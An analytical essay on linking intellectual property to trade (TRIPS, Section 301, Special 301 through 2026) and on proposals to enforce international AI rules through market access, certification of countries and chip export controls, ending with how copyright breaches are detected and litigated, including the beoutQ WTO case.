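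A multilateral agreement also appealed to developing countries as protection from the United States. GRAIN reports that negotiators from rich countries and the GATT secretariat told these countries that such an agreement might limit the use of Section 301. A government could reasonably prefer fixed rules and a neutral tribunal to an annual US list. On 15 April 1994, more than a hundred ministers met in Marrakesh and signed the results of the negotiations.

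### When linkage makes a promise hold

A simple game theory model shows why linking two issues can make states keep promises they would otherwise break, and why it can also backfire.

Suppose two governments have made each other a promise, and in each period each decides whether to keep it. A government that cheats gains *g* once, before the other reacts. The other then stops cooperating permanently, and the cheat loses *l* in every later period. Future losses count for less than present ones. If *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit in the next period, the stream of losses is worth *l* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + ...), and the sum in brackets equals *d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating does not pay as long as

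*g* ≤ *d*/(1 − *d*) × *l*

With *d* = 0.8, the multiplier is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five cases show what linkage does:

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Loss per later period | Loss × 4 | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property alone | 10 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Trade alone | 5 | 4 | 16 | Yes |
| The two linked | 15 | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| Trade alone, with a smaller loss | 5 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
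| The two linked, with the smaller trade loss | 15 | 3 | 12 | No |

An agreement on intellectual property alone fails because a country that copies foreign medicines gains a lot and loses little if foreigners then copy its few inventions. A trade agreement holds easily, with a surplus of 11. Linking the two agreements lets that surplus cover the shortfall of 6 on intellectual property.

With the smaller trade loss, trade has only 3 to spare, which is too little to sustain the linked agreement, even though trade alone would have survived. Cheating on intellectual property alone would still not be worthwhile, since a government would gain 10 and lose 12. But a government that is going to lose its trade benefits anyway may as well break its trade promises too, and cheating on both gains it 15, more than the 12 it loses. Adding a difficult subject to a trade agreement can therefore put the trade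 at risk.

The result also depends on how far ahead governments look. The successful linked agreement holds only if *d* is at least 0.75, and a minister who expects to lose office next year may act as if it were much lower. The model also assumes that the other side will notice cheating and carry out its threat, which is a large assumption because a tariff on Korean televisions also raises prices for Americans.

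### Whether trade treaties work better than others

If linkage is powerful, treaties with trade at stake should change behavior more than others. The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by the lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Hoffman's own account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with another member of the team.

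The review sorted treaties into six fields. Those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, adds that outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. The team had planned the comparisons by field and by enforcement in a published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not simply pick the patterns that turned out well.

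These results fit the case for linkage but do not prove it. The trade treaties in the review mostly dealt with trade and finance. Finding that tariff agreements increase trade does not show that trade penalties make countries meet other obligations, such as protecting copyright. Trade and finance treaties also worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This suggests governments complied largely because they wanted what the treaties provided, so adding a subject they do not want might not work as well.

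Countries also choose which treaties to sign. A government that has decided to open its economy will both join a trade agreement and trade more, so a study can easily attribute the whole increase to the agreement. In the review's most surprising result, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labor. Other changes in the same countries probably caused this, not the convention, and if so, similar changes may explain some of the successes.

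The timing of the effects is also hard to interpret. They were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Hoffman concludes that negotiation itself influences governments. That may be right, but many governments change their laws before they ratify, as the United States did for the Marrakesh Treaty, so measuring from ratification misses part of the effect. The 53 treaties studied are also only about one in 5,000 of the more than 250,000 that exist, and they are not a random sample.

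The histories of Korea and Brazil are better evidence about tying intellectual property to trade than this review is, because in both countries a trade threat came before a specific change in the law. But they cover only two countries.

### Whether the weaker states really agreed

Critics of TRIPS say that developing countries did not freely consent to it. Drahos and Braithwaite argue in *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* that the United States used its trade power to crush resistance. South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), a participant's account, holds that developed countries essentially dictated the terms and that coercion explains the outcome better than bargaining between equals.

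Whether this is fair depends on what one compares the package with. Suppose TRIPS costs a country 3 a year and the new access for its clothing and crops is worth 2. The package leaves it worse off by 1 than under the old GATT, but if refusing means losing existing access worth 6, it will still sign. If the new access is worth 5 instead, the country gains 2 and also signs, so its signature doesn't show whether it gained or lost compared with the old GATT. By the estimates of Hémous and colleagues, China and India gained from the tariff and patent changes together, but small countries with little to export may well have lost.

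Defenders reply that developing countries were active negotiators and won real concessions, including flexible rules on compulsory licenses and extra time to comply. Ungphakorn (2015), in *How dialogue of the deaf produced a sound tool for policy making*, reviews a book of recollections by the negotiators, among them officials from India, Brazil, Argentina and Malaysia, and thinks well of the agreement they produced.

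Another reply is that the complaints have faded. *TRIPS and Its Contents* (Yu, 2020) observes that the agreement's twenty-fifth anniversary passed almost unnoticed, and that officials in developing countries now often cite TRIPS standards as proof that their protection is sufficient. Yu offers several explanations. TRIPS proved more flexible than critics had feared and did not make laws uniform, many developing countries became richer, and some of the rules went out of date. TRIPS also came to look moderate beside the stricter demands that followed.

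However, acceptance in 2019 doesn't show that countries consented in 1994, because people get used to rules they never wanted, particularly when the alternative is worse. The charge of coercion fits the Section 301 cases well, since the United States punished Brazil for breaking a rule that Brazil had never accepted. The charge is weaker for the Uruguay Round because the package included benefits that developing countries had wanted for decades, but they negotiated it under threat of the same kind of punishment. India dropped its opposition to discussing standards in April 1989, and the United States put India on the priority watch list the next month.

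### Whether intellectual property belonged in trade law

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati supports free trade and objected to TRIPS for that reason. When two countries cut tariffs, both usually gain, because each can buy more cheaply what the other makes better. But when a country that invents little lengthens its patents, most of the resulting payments go abroad. Yu quotes Bhagwati's complaint that TRIPS "does not involve mutual gain" and makes the WTO a collector of payments for multinational companies. Abbott recalls that Bhagwati thought TRIPS would change the character of the trade system, and that governments set this concern aside because powerful industries wanted the agreement.

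The case for including intellectual property in trade agreements is reasonable for some goods. If a country abolishes its tariff on foreign films but lets local firms copy them freely, the tariff cut is worth little to the foreign studio. Counterfeit goods also cross borders, and the original GATT already let members stop imports that infringed patents, trademarks or copyright. The case is much weaker for the length of drug patents, because shortening a patent from 20 years to 10 would not close a market to foreign drugs.

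Supporters can also say that the package as a whole brought mutual gain, even if the intellectual property rules did not. That defense is fair, but it would justify adding almost any subject that a powerful member cared about. In 1996 WTO ministers declined to add labor standards and left them to the International Labour Organization. Trade theory gives no reason to treat patents as a trade issue but not child labor. Large exporting industries in rich countries wanted patent rules in the system, while many developing countries feared that labor standards would become an excuse for tariffs.

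### Stricter deals after 1995

TRIPS set minimum standards, so any member could still press another for stronger protection, and within a few years the United States was doing so in bilateral trade agreements. Lawyers call the stronger terms in these agreements "TRIPS-plus". Typical examples are a copyright term of the author's life plus 70 years, longer patents on medicines to make up for delays in approval, and a period of at least five years in which generic manufacturers may not rely on the original company's test data.

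Australia accepted the longer copyright term in its agreement with the United States, which took effect in January 2005. In return, Australian exporters got better access to the American market. The works of an Australian novelist who died in 1955 would have become free to copy at the end of 2005, but they stayed in copyright until the end of 2025.

The most-favored-nation clause normally extends promises of stronger intellectual property protection in bilateral deals to companies from every WTO member, so European and Japanese companies gain from agreements that their governments did not negotiate. Because the clause has no general exception for later bilateral deals, each one can raise protection for companies from all members, and the system has no comparable mechanism for lowering it.

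The move to smaller deals became deliberate after WTO talks in Cancún collapsed in 2003. Yu recounts that Robert Zoellick, then the US Trade Representative, divided the world into "can-do" and "won't-do" countries and planned to pursue free trade only with the first group. Rich countries later drafted the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement outside the WTO and WIPO. WIPO's head worried that these countries were taking matters into their own hands. The European Parliament rejected the agreement in 2012 after street protests, and the agreement never came into force.

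The newest American deals differ from the earlier ones. Abbott describes one that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025, whose intellectual property provision places obligations only on Malaysia, including criminal and border enforcement against piracy. No tribunal decides disputes, and a party that believes the other has broken the agreement may act under its own law. The text also leaves either side free to impose extra tariffs for reasons such as national security. Abbott nevertheless expects the substance of TRIPS to outlast the WTO's decline, because members have written it into their own laws and newer agreements refer to it.

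### Special 301 in 2026

The Trade Representative's office still uses the watch lists. For its report of 30 April 2026, it reviewed more than 100 trading partners and listed 26, according to USTR (2026). Vietnam is the only priority foreign country. Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Venezuela are on the priority watch list. The other 19 are on the milder watch list, including Canada and the European Union, which is new this year. Argentina and Mexico moved down to this list after improving their policies. Piracy Monitor's *USTR 2026 Special 301 report details IPR concerns* quotes the report's brief discussion of AI, which supports voluntary licensing and laws that make AI developers respect copyright.

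In July 2026 the United States again used Section 301 against Brazil, where the tariffs of 1988 had little effect, and put a 25% tariff on certain goods. Intellectual property is only one of the six grounds USTR (2026) gives, which also include ethanol, illegal deforestation and electronic payments. Because the tariff rests on so many complaints, Brazil cannot know how much relief it would get by improving its patent office. Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026) reports that coffee, beef and some orange products are exempt. Exempting these goods, which American shoppers would miss, weakens the penalty.

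Vietnam's case has followed the 1988 law's timetable. The investigation began in May, and in November the Trade Representative's office extended the deadline by three months to 28 February 2027. The Nation Thailand's *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026) reports that Vietnam is the first country in 13 years to be named a priority foreign country, and that the findings could lead to new tariffs. But Vietnamese exports already face a general tariff of 12.5%, which Washington introduced in July over goods made with forced labor, and a separate inquiry concerns excess factory capacity. American producers of steel, seafood and plywood are asking for more duties.

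A trade threat works only if a country can avoid the tariffs by complying. In the model, if a country expects to lose half its trade benefits no matter what it does, cheating puts only the other half at risk. The added loss from cheating falls from 4 to 2 per period, and the linked agreement no longer holds. Vietnam has much more at stake in the American market than in pirated films, and it may well settle. But each tariff Washington imposes for another reason leaves the United States with less to offer in exchange for better copyright enforcement.

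## Market access and chip exports as enforcement for AI rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in 2023 by Robert Trager and 11 co-authors, contains the most detailed plan for enforcing AI rules through trade. An international body would decide which countries met a common AI standard, whereas the United States drew up its intellectual property watch lists alone. Member countries would stop buying AI products from countries that did not meet the standard and stop selling them chips.

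### Certifying countries instead of companies

The proposed International AI Organization would check whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and whether its regulators could enforce them. To pass, a country might have to license the training and release of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. It might also have to license all data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips and forbid them from renting computing power to unlicensed developers.

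The organization would normally inspect the national regulator, which would inspect the companies. An inspector who studies a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety may also learn how to copy its methods, and governments would worry that the inspector might pass them on. A country with too few experts could ask the organization to inspect its companies directly.

The plan leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. A government could therefore move a risky project into its defense ministry and keep its certificate.

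Civil aviation already works much like this. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the American aviation regulator can ban airlines from a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also assesses countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, which suggests that such lists can change laws. Nobody can measure money laundering well, so it is much harder to tell whether the lists reduce it, as the proposal acknowledges.

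Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could found the organization and that others would join to keep their access to those states' markets.

### Making enforcement the default

Trade penalties usually suffer from a collective-action problem, in which each country wants the others to do the punishing. Suppose the organization has ten members, and a ban on AI products from an uncertified country costs each member that imposes it $2 billion a year in lost trade. Each ban also pressures that country to improve, which is worth $500 million to every member. One ban therefore brings the group $5 billion in benefits and costs $2 billion. But the member that imposes it gets only $500 million of the benefit and loses $1.5 billion overall, so each member waits for the others to act.

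The proposal addresses this by making the bans a condition of certification. A member that refused to write them into its law would lose its certificate, and the other nine would have to apply their bans to it too. If its trade with them in AI products and chips is worth $20 billion a year, it will accept the $2 billion cost. Once the bans are in national law, they also stay in force without any new decision. Members that wanted to stop enforcing them would have to organize a change in the rules, so they would now face the collective-action problem.

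This works only if the other members can afford to exclude a country that refuses. If the United States refused, the other nine would have to give up American models and chips, perhaps at a cost of $50 billion a year each, and they would probably change the rule instead. Even according to the proposal, the departure of a key state could set off a chain of exits that left the bans voluntary or ended the scheme. The mechanism would therefore put strong pressure on middle-sized countries but little on the one or two whose developers matter most.

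The United States is already trying something similar with forced labor. In July 2026 it put tariffs on about 60 countries for failing to ban imports made with forced labor, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia among 60 nations hit by new 10pct US tariff* (2026). Malaysia's rate is 10%, compared with 12.5% for Vietnam. Yusof (2026), in *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*, reports that the lower rate depends on reforms Malaysia has promised, and that a separate American inquiry into excess factory capacity could raise it anyway. If many of these countries ban such imports in the next year or two, that part of the AI proposal will look more practical. But it won't show whether ten members would enforce a rule against one another, because the pressure came from one very large market.

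### What a customs officer could see

An aviation ban is easy to enforce because a plane has to land at an airport. The AI proposal would bar products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and how hard that ban is to enforce depends on where the AI is.

Market access is easiest to restrict for a chatbot that a company sells by subscription. A regulator can find out who runs it, order app stores to remove it and stop payments to the company. Some people will get around the block, but the company will lose most of its business customers.

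A car or toy with a model inside it is harder to check. An inspector can copy the model's file, compute a hash (a short string that identifies the file's exact contents) and compare it with the hashes of known models. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and manufacturers often adjust a model before they install it. Experts can still compare two sets of weights statistically and often tell that one derives from the other. They have much less evidence if the manufacturer trained a new model on the banned model's answers.

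The proposal includes import standards for any AI involved in developing a product. When AI only helped to design or make the product, inspectors cannot detect it by examining, for example, a shirt whose pattern was drawn by a model. The proposal cites the chain-of-custody audits used to certify sustainable timber, in which each company that handles the wood records where it came from. Such audits would be harder for a car than for a sawmill with a limited number of suppliers, because a car contains thousands of parts from hundreds of companies, and an engineer at any of them might have briefly used a banned model.

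A list of companies would be more practical. American customs officers already stop goods from companies on a forced labor list unless the importer can show that the goods were made without forced labor. For AI, a government could list developers from uncertified countries, make importers declare that their products contain none of those developers' models, and punish false declarations. This would work reasonably well for online services and for models inside products. Extending it to everything that AI helped to design would burden honest importers and catch few dishonest ones, so a treaty should not cover goods that AI only helped to design.

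### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Within two weeks Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model to their cloud customers.

Suppose the United States had already banned AI from uncertified countries, and China had no certificate. Microsoft and Amazon would have had to remove DeepSeek's R1, and most large American companies would have stopped using it. But DeepSeek was giving the model's weights away, so it would have lost no sales of them. Anyone who had downloaded the model would still have had it, and criminals would have ignored the ban.

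An import ban can still hurt a developer that publishes weights to attract customers for its paid services. It does much less to protect the public, because the people most likely to misuse a model are the least likely to obey the ban. Restricting chips is a more promising way to protect the public, since it can stop a developer from training the model.

### Whether trade law allows the bans

WTO members have promised not to ban one another's goods, so an import ban on AI products would need an exception. The proposal's legal appendix argues that such a ban would probably qualify. That is plausible for a carefully designed ban, but the appendix leaves out several conditions.

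The WTO has separate agreements for goods, such as a car with an AI model inside it, and services, such as a chatbot subscription. Countries have to open their markets only to the services they listed, but many listed computer services long before chatbots existed. WTO judges have applied such promises to newer technology. In 2009, for example, they held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold online.

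Both agreements allow measures that are necessary to protect human life or health. According to the appendix, judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important enough. Whether excluding models from a market would help prevent one is more doubtful if people can download the same models for free. An exporting country could argue that testing each model before sale would restrict trade less than excluding every model from that country. The best reply is that testing a finished model cannot show whether the developer protects its weights from theft, or how it uses stronger models it has not released.

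Even a necessary ban must not discriminate unfairly. In the closest precedent, an American law barred shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 WTO judges ruled against how the United States applied the law, because it required other countries to adopt essentially its own program and had negotiated seriously with only some of the affected countries. The United States then agreed to accept different programs that were comparably effective, and the judges upheld the revised ban in 2001 when Malaysia complained again. An AI certificate based on a country's laws could therefore be legal, as long as countries could earn it by different methods.

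A government would also have to hold its own companies to the same standard. In 2005 the United States failed to justify its ban on foreign gambling websites, partly because American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. A country that barred untested foreign AI models but allowed untested domestic ones would have the same problem.

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade favors national rules for goods when those rules follow international standards, and the appendix expects the new organization to supply the standards. But under the agreement, a body is international only if all WTO members can join it, so an organization limited to a few major states would not qualify.

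The appendix also relies on the security exceptions. It quotes the words that let a state take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but the exceptions limit such action mainly to nuclear materials, military supplies, and war "or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, and in 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that an emergency justified its steel tariffs. The United States does not accept these rulings. When China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, Washington replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security.

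Chip controls are easier to justify under the WTO's security exceptions than a ban on cars or toys, because armed forces also use advanced chips. In either case, a powerful state that considers a ban vital to its security is unlikely to drop it because of a WTO ruling.

### The European Union's market

In the 1980s the United States, which had the largest market, wanted stronger intellectual property rules. The European Union has the most developed binding rules for AI and a market of about 450 million people, but its market is not the largest and it has few of the leading AI developers.

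Companies have changed their behavior before to keep access to the European market. The proposal cites the European privacy law of 2016. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted European privacy policy to keep their market access, and the law influenced company policies and regulation in at least 120 countries.

AI developers have more ways to avoid European rules. They can release a model in Europe late or not at all. In 2024, Meta withheld its first image-capable Llama models from Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer can also train a powerful model and use it only for its own research, without selling anything in Europe.

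Europe would also lose a lot by excluding a leading model. When the United States threatened tariffs on Korean televisions, Americans could buy Japanese ones. If the best models all come from American companies, a European business that loses access to them has no equal substitute, while its competitors abroad can still use them.

The European Union can therefore impose requirements that cost developers little compared with what they earn in Europe. A company that makes $5 billion a year in Europe will spend $50 million on tests and documents to keep selling there. But it would probably leave the market rather than give up a lead over rivals that it valued at $20 billion. On these figures, the EU could use market access to secure testing and incident reports, but not a worldwide delay in training the next model.

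### The supply of chips

The United States and its partners have more leverage through chips. American companies design most advanced AI chips. A Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them and depends on machines from a Dutch company. A country can write its own AI software much more easily than it can replace this supply chain.

The United States tightened its export controls again on 19 November 2026. Previously, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could often rent time on them in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to provide chips for data centers that sell "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. They also need licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because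 the government fears that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned users in those five countries are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

Many restricted chips have reached China despite the controls. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up there. That is about a million chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A million H100s working together could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours, although smuggled chips are probably too scattered to be used that way. The controls may still have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China.

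China also has leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After China restricted these exports in 2025, the United States made a deal with China that suspended for one year a US rule extending export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

A bigger problem for AI safety is that the chip controls have a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to protect national security and American leadership in technology. A Chinese developer cannot get more chips by testing its models better or guarding their weights, so the controls give it no reason to do either. They may even encourage it to cut corners on safety to catch up with fewer chips.

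The United States could use its chip export controls to enforce AI rules by offering licenses to countries that met a common safety standard. But the chips would also help those countries compete with American developers, and the controls are meant to keep China from doing that. American officials would have to decide whether an agreement that made Chinese AI safer was worth a smaller American lead, and so far they have put keeping the lead first.

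### When the gain from cheating is very large

If countries discount the future as in the earlier model, a country comes out ahead by cheating when it gains more than four times the yearly loss that follows. Suppose a country could gain $400 billion by secretly training a much stronger model than a treaty allowed, and the penalties would cost it $60 billion a year. It would cheat, because four times $60 billion is only $240 billion. The penalties would have to reach $100 billion a year to stop it.

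These figures are invented, and the real gain could be far larger if the new model gave the country an economic or military advantage for decades. The country might also expect the penalties to end early, because other countries would want its technology. If the penalties lasted three years, their present value would fall from $240 billion to about $117 billion. Trade penalties strong enough to protect drug patents could easily be too weak to enforce AI rules.

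Withholding chips has an advantage over tariffs because it also reduces what a country can gain by cheating. If the country could train only a weaker model without new chips, and the gain fell to $200 billion, penalties worth $240 billion would be enough to deter it. But this works only if the country is short of chips when training starts. A country could follow the rules for two years, stockpile imported chips and then cheat, so suppliers would need to limit deliveries and know roughly how many chips each country already had.

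### What trade agreements say about AI

In most trade agreements that mention AI, governments promise only to cooperate. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, for example, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI, a promise a government could keep while doing very little.

Rules on source code are firmer. The 2018 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of letting it sell software. Such clauses protect companies from governments that might pass their secrets to local competitors. They could also hinder a regulator that needs to inspect an AI system, so the agreement allows access for a specific investigation or examination. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting a similar ban in WTO talks on digital trade because it wanted more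 freedom to regulate technology companies.

It returned to such clauses in the agreement it signed with Malaysia in October 2025. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) reproduces the text. None of the main articles deals with AI by name, but several would affect it:

| Malaysia's promise | Possible effect on AI rules |
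|---|---|
| Not to discriminate against American digital services | Malaysia could not easily ban American models for lacking a certificate, though a footnote preserves its right to regulate in the public interest |
| Not to demand access to technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business | Malaysia might be unable to require routine inspection of a model's weights |
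| To consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that jeopardizes essential US interests | Washington could press Malaysia to stay out of an AI agreement it disliked |
| To match American import restrictions on other countries when the two share a security concern | An American ban on a third country's AI could spread to Malaysia |
| To align with American export controls | Malaysia would help to enforce the chip controls |

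The clause on technology matters most for safety testing. It has an exception that lets a regulator obtain source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection. Model weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and a test of every model before release is not obviously a "specific" inspection. Malaysia could argue that its right to regulate covers such tests, but the footnote on that right belongs to the article on discrimination, not the one on technology. A future agreement could avoid the dispute by stating that governments may test AI models for safety.

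The duty to match import restrictions resembles the one that Trager and co-authors would place on all members of their proposed organization, except that the United States decides what to restrict. Agreements like this could quickly spread an AI safety standard if the United States ever adopted one, but they could spread a purely commercial restriction just as quickly.

Malaysia has not yet ratified the agreement. Its trade minister said in July that the government would carry out assessments and involve members of parliament before deciding (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Ratification may not seem urgent, because Malaysia's trade with the United States grew by 10.1% in the first four months of the year without it (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026).

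Signing has not spared Malaysia from American pressure either. The agreement allows the United States to consider Malaysia's cooperation when it administers export controls. Thirteen months later, Malaysia was among the five countries for which the United States newly required chip export licenses. Other governments may conclude that cooperation brings them little benefit, which would make future offers of chips in return for safety less persuasive.

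### Trade pressure against AI rules

A country can also use trade threats to weaken another country's regulation. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from European Union countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On 21 July, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 members of Congress had asked for trade investigations of European technology rules.

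Two days later the European Union fined Google €890 million for using its search engine and app store to favor its own services. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, predicted "a substantial TARIFF," and asserted that the fines on American companies would be reversed, as Superville and Binkley report in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). The administration had just used the same law for its forced labor tariffs, after the Supreme Court struck down Trump's largest earlier tariffs.

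These disputes were about competition law and taxes, but the European Union's AI Act also allows large fines, and its strictest duties apply to several of the same American companies. The Commission has to expect that a heavy fine on one of them could lead to tariffs on European cars or wine, so it might settle for a smaller fine or a promise to improve, even if the company had skipped an important safety test.

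The pressure would be worse for a smaller country. Suppose one exports $50 billion of goods a year to the United States and is considering a law that requires safety tests for foreign models. A 10% tariff would add as much as $5 billion a year to the cost of those exports, while much of the law's safety benefit would go to people in other countries. Its government could easily decide to leave the testing to others.

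An AI treaty could reduce this danger if members promised not to impose trade penalties on a country for applying the common standard. The standard would have to be precise enough for members to tell a genuine safety test from an excuse to keep out foreign companies. The promise would also have to be explicit, since TRIPS did not stop the United States from using Section 301.

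## How breaches are found

A government can impose a trade penalty only after someone notices a breach. In copyright, the owner usually notices it, and the treaties have worked for more than a century without inspectors.

### Why copyright needs no inspectors

Commercial pirates sell openly, as Harper did with *A Christmas Carol*, and the copyright owner has a reason to look for them. If piracy costs a publisher $200,000 a year in one city, it makes sense to pay an investigator $10,000 to visit the bookshops. The publisher recognizes its own books at a glance, whereas a government inspector would have to know every publisher's catalogue.

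Private detection works less well when copying happens out of sight. Outsiders can't see when a company installs a program on 50 computers with a license for one, so the software industry relies on tips from employees and sometimes pays for them. Infringement of patents on manufacturing methods is even harder to detect, because two identical pills can come from different processes and only the manufacturer knows which one it used. TRIPS therefore shifts the burden of proof in some cases, such as when the product is new. A court can then presume that the manufacturer used the patented process unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

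### What TRIPS gives the owner

An owner who has found a pirate needs a court or the police to act against the pirate. The Berne Convention left remedies mostly to national law, but the WTO's TRIPS agreement has 21 articles on enforcement. Under these, courts must be able to order a pirate to stop, pay damages and hand over evidence. If the evidence might disappear, a judge must be able to act before the pirate hears of the case.

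Customs officers must also be able to hold pirated goods at the border. The rights owner applies in writing, with evidence and a description of the goods. Once customs has stopped a shipment, the rights owner normally has ten working days to start a case, or up to 20 with an extension. Otherwise the importer gets the goods back. The authorities can demand a deposit from the rights owner to compensate an innocent importer. Countries need not check exports, and they may ignore small quantities in travelers' luggage.

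Finally, countries must treat willful copyright piracy on a commercial scale as a crime, with prison terms or fines high enough to deter it.

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that the enforcement duties in TRIPS describe results rather than methods, which explains vague words such as "effective" and "reasonable". The vagueness let countries with very different courts accept the same text. TRIPS also lets each country decide how much of its law enforcement budget goes to intellectual property, so a government can pass every required law and still give the police almost no money to enforce them.

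### From a pirated channel to a WTO complaint

In 2017 the Qatari broadcaster beIN held exclusive rights to show many of the world's biggest sports competitions in Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar that June and blocked beIN's website. In August a service called beoutQ began streaming beIN's channels with its own logo in place of beIN's.

beIN had no trouble discovering this, since anyone could watch its pictures on the pirate's channels. The report of the WTO panel that later heard the case describes the rest of the evidence. Saudi shops sold beoutQ's receivers for about $100, and in September 2018 investigators found them in 16 shops in three cities. beoutQ even published its advertising rates, including a package for English football at about $667,000.

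beIN should have gone to a Saudi court next, but it never filed a case there. Qatar argued that Saudi measures against expressing sympathy for Qatar put local lawyers at legal risk. In October 2018 Qatar's government took the matter to the WTO. Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar, so WTO staff passed documents between them. According to Qatar, one of its witnesses had worked for beoutQ and feared for his own safety and his family's, so he testified only on condition of witness protection.

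The panel published its findings in June 2020. According to IRIS's *WTO*, a summary in a European legal newsletter, the panel found that Saudi Arabia had kept beIN from using Saudi civil courts and had not applied criminal procedures to beoutQ despite evidence that people under Saudi jurisdiction ran it. The panel accepted Saudi Arabia's national security defense for the civil courts but not for the failure to prosecute, although Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia committed to fighting copyright piracy* reported that the defense had been "fully accepted". antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020) explains that Saudi Arabia appealed in July, when unfilled vacancies left the WTO's appeals body unable to hear the case.

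The piracy was public from its first day, yet a ruling took almost three years. Owners can detect copying themselves, but they still depend on the government of the country where it happens. If that government won't act, the owner's own government has to take over.

### What governments tell one another

TRIPS also has an official source of information, because members must send their intellectual property laws, and any changes, to the TRIPS Council, the WTO committee that monitors the agreement. Other members then ask questions about these laws in the Council, and a WTO guide describes the extensive record of answers. A government can use this process to find a gap in another country's law without starting a dispute.

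Many WTO members have stopped reporting. The WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026) counts 71 notifications from 18 members in 2025, compared with an average of 132.5 a year over the past two decades. Excluding the least-developed countries, 42 members have sent nothing in 15 years, including 18% of developed members. Nearly half of all WTO members have not updated their contact points for enforcement since 2010. Members lose little by not reporting, and governments can usually look up each other's laws.

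The larger weakness is that the process reviews statutes rather than how they are enforced. Members fill in a checklist on enforcement, but under the WTO decision that introduced it, they need to show only how their legislation meets each requirement. A country can truthfully answer that its courts have the power to imprison pirates even if they have never imprisoned one.

### Changing the law and enforcing it

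A shopkeeper who earns $20,000 a year from pirated discs may not care much about a new law with a $50,000 fine. If the police catch one shop in 100 each year, the fine averages $500 per shop. Doubling the fine raises that average to $1,000, while catching ten shops in 100 at the original fine raises it to $5,000, still less than the shopkeeper earns. Changing the statute is also much cheaper for a government than hiring police and judges. Yu recounts that rich countries began complaining about weak protection and enforcement soon after developing countries' main deadline passed in January 2000.

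Measuring the problem is difficult because many of the figures come from industries that want stronger enforcement, and some have contributed to the American Special 301 lists. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, put China's software piracy rate at 92% in 2001, the year China joined the WTO and revised its copyright law, and at 92% again in 2003. The figure had fallen to 77% by 2011, but by then Chinese incomes had grown and the government had ordered computer makers to install licensed operating systems.

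Estimated software piracy rates depend heavily on assumptions. If a country has 10 million computers with five commercial programs on each, and companies have sold 20 million programs, then 30 million of the 50 million copies are unlicensed, a piracy rate of 60%. If the average computer has four programs, the rate is 50%. Other figures have no known basis. In 2010 the U.S. Government Accountability Office tried to trace a widely quoted FBI estimate that counterfeiting cost American businesses $200 billion to $250 billion a year. The FBI had no record of the data or method behind it.

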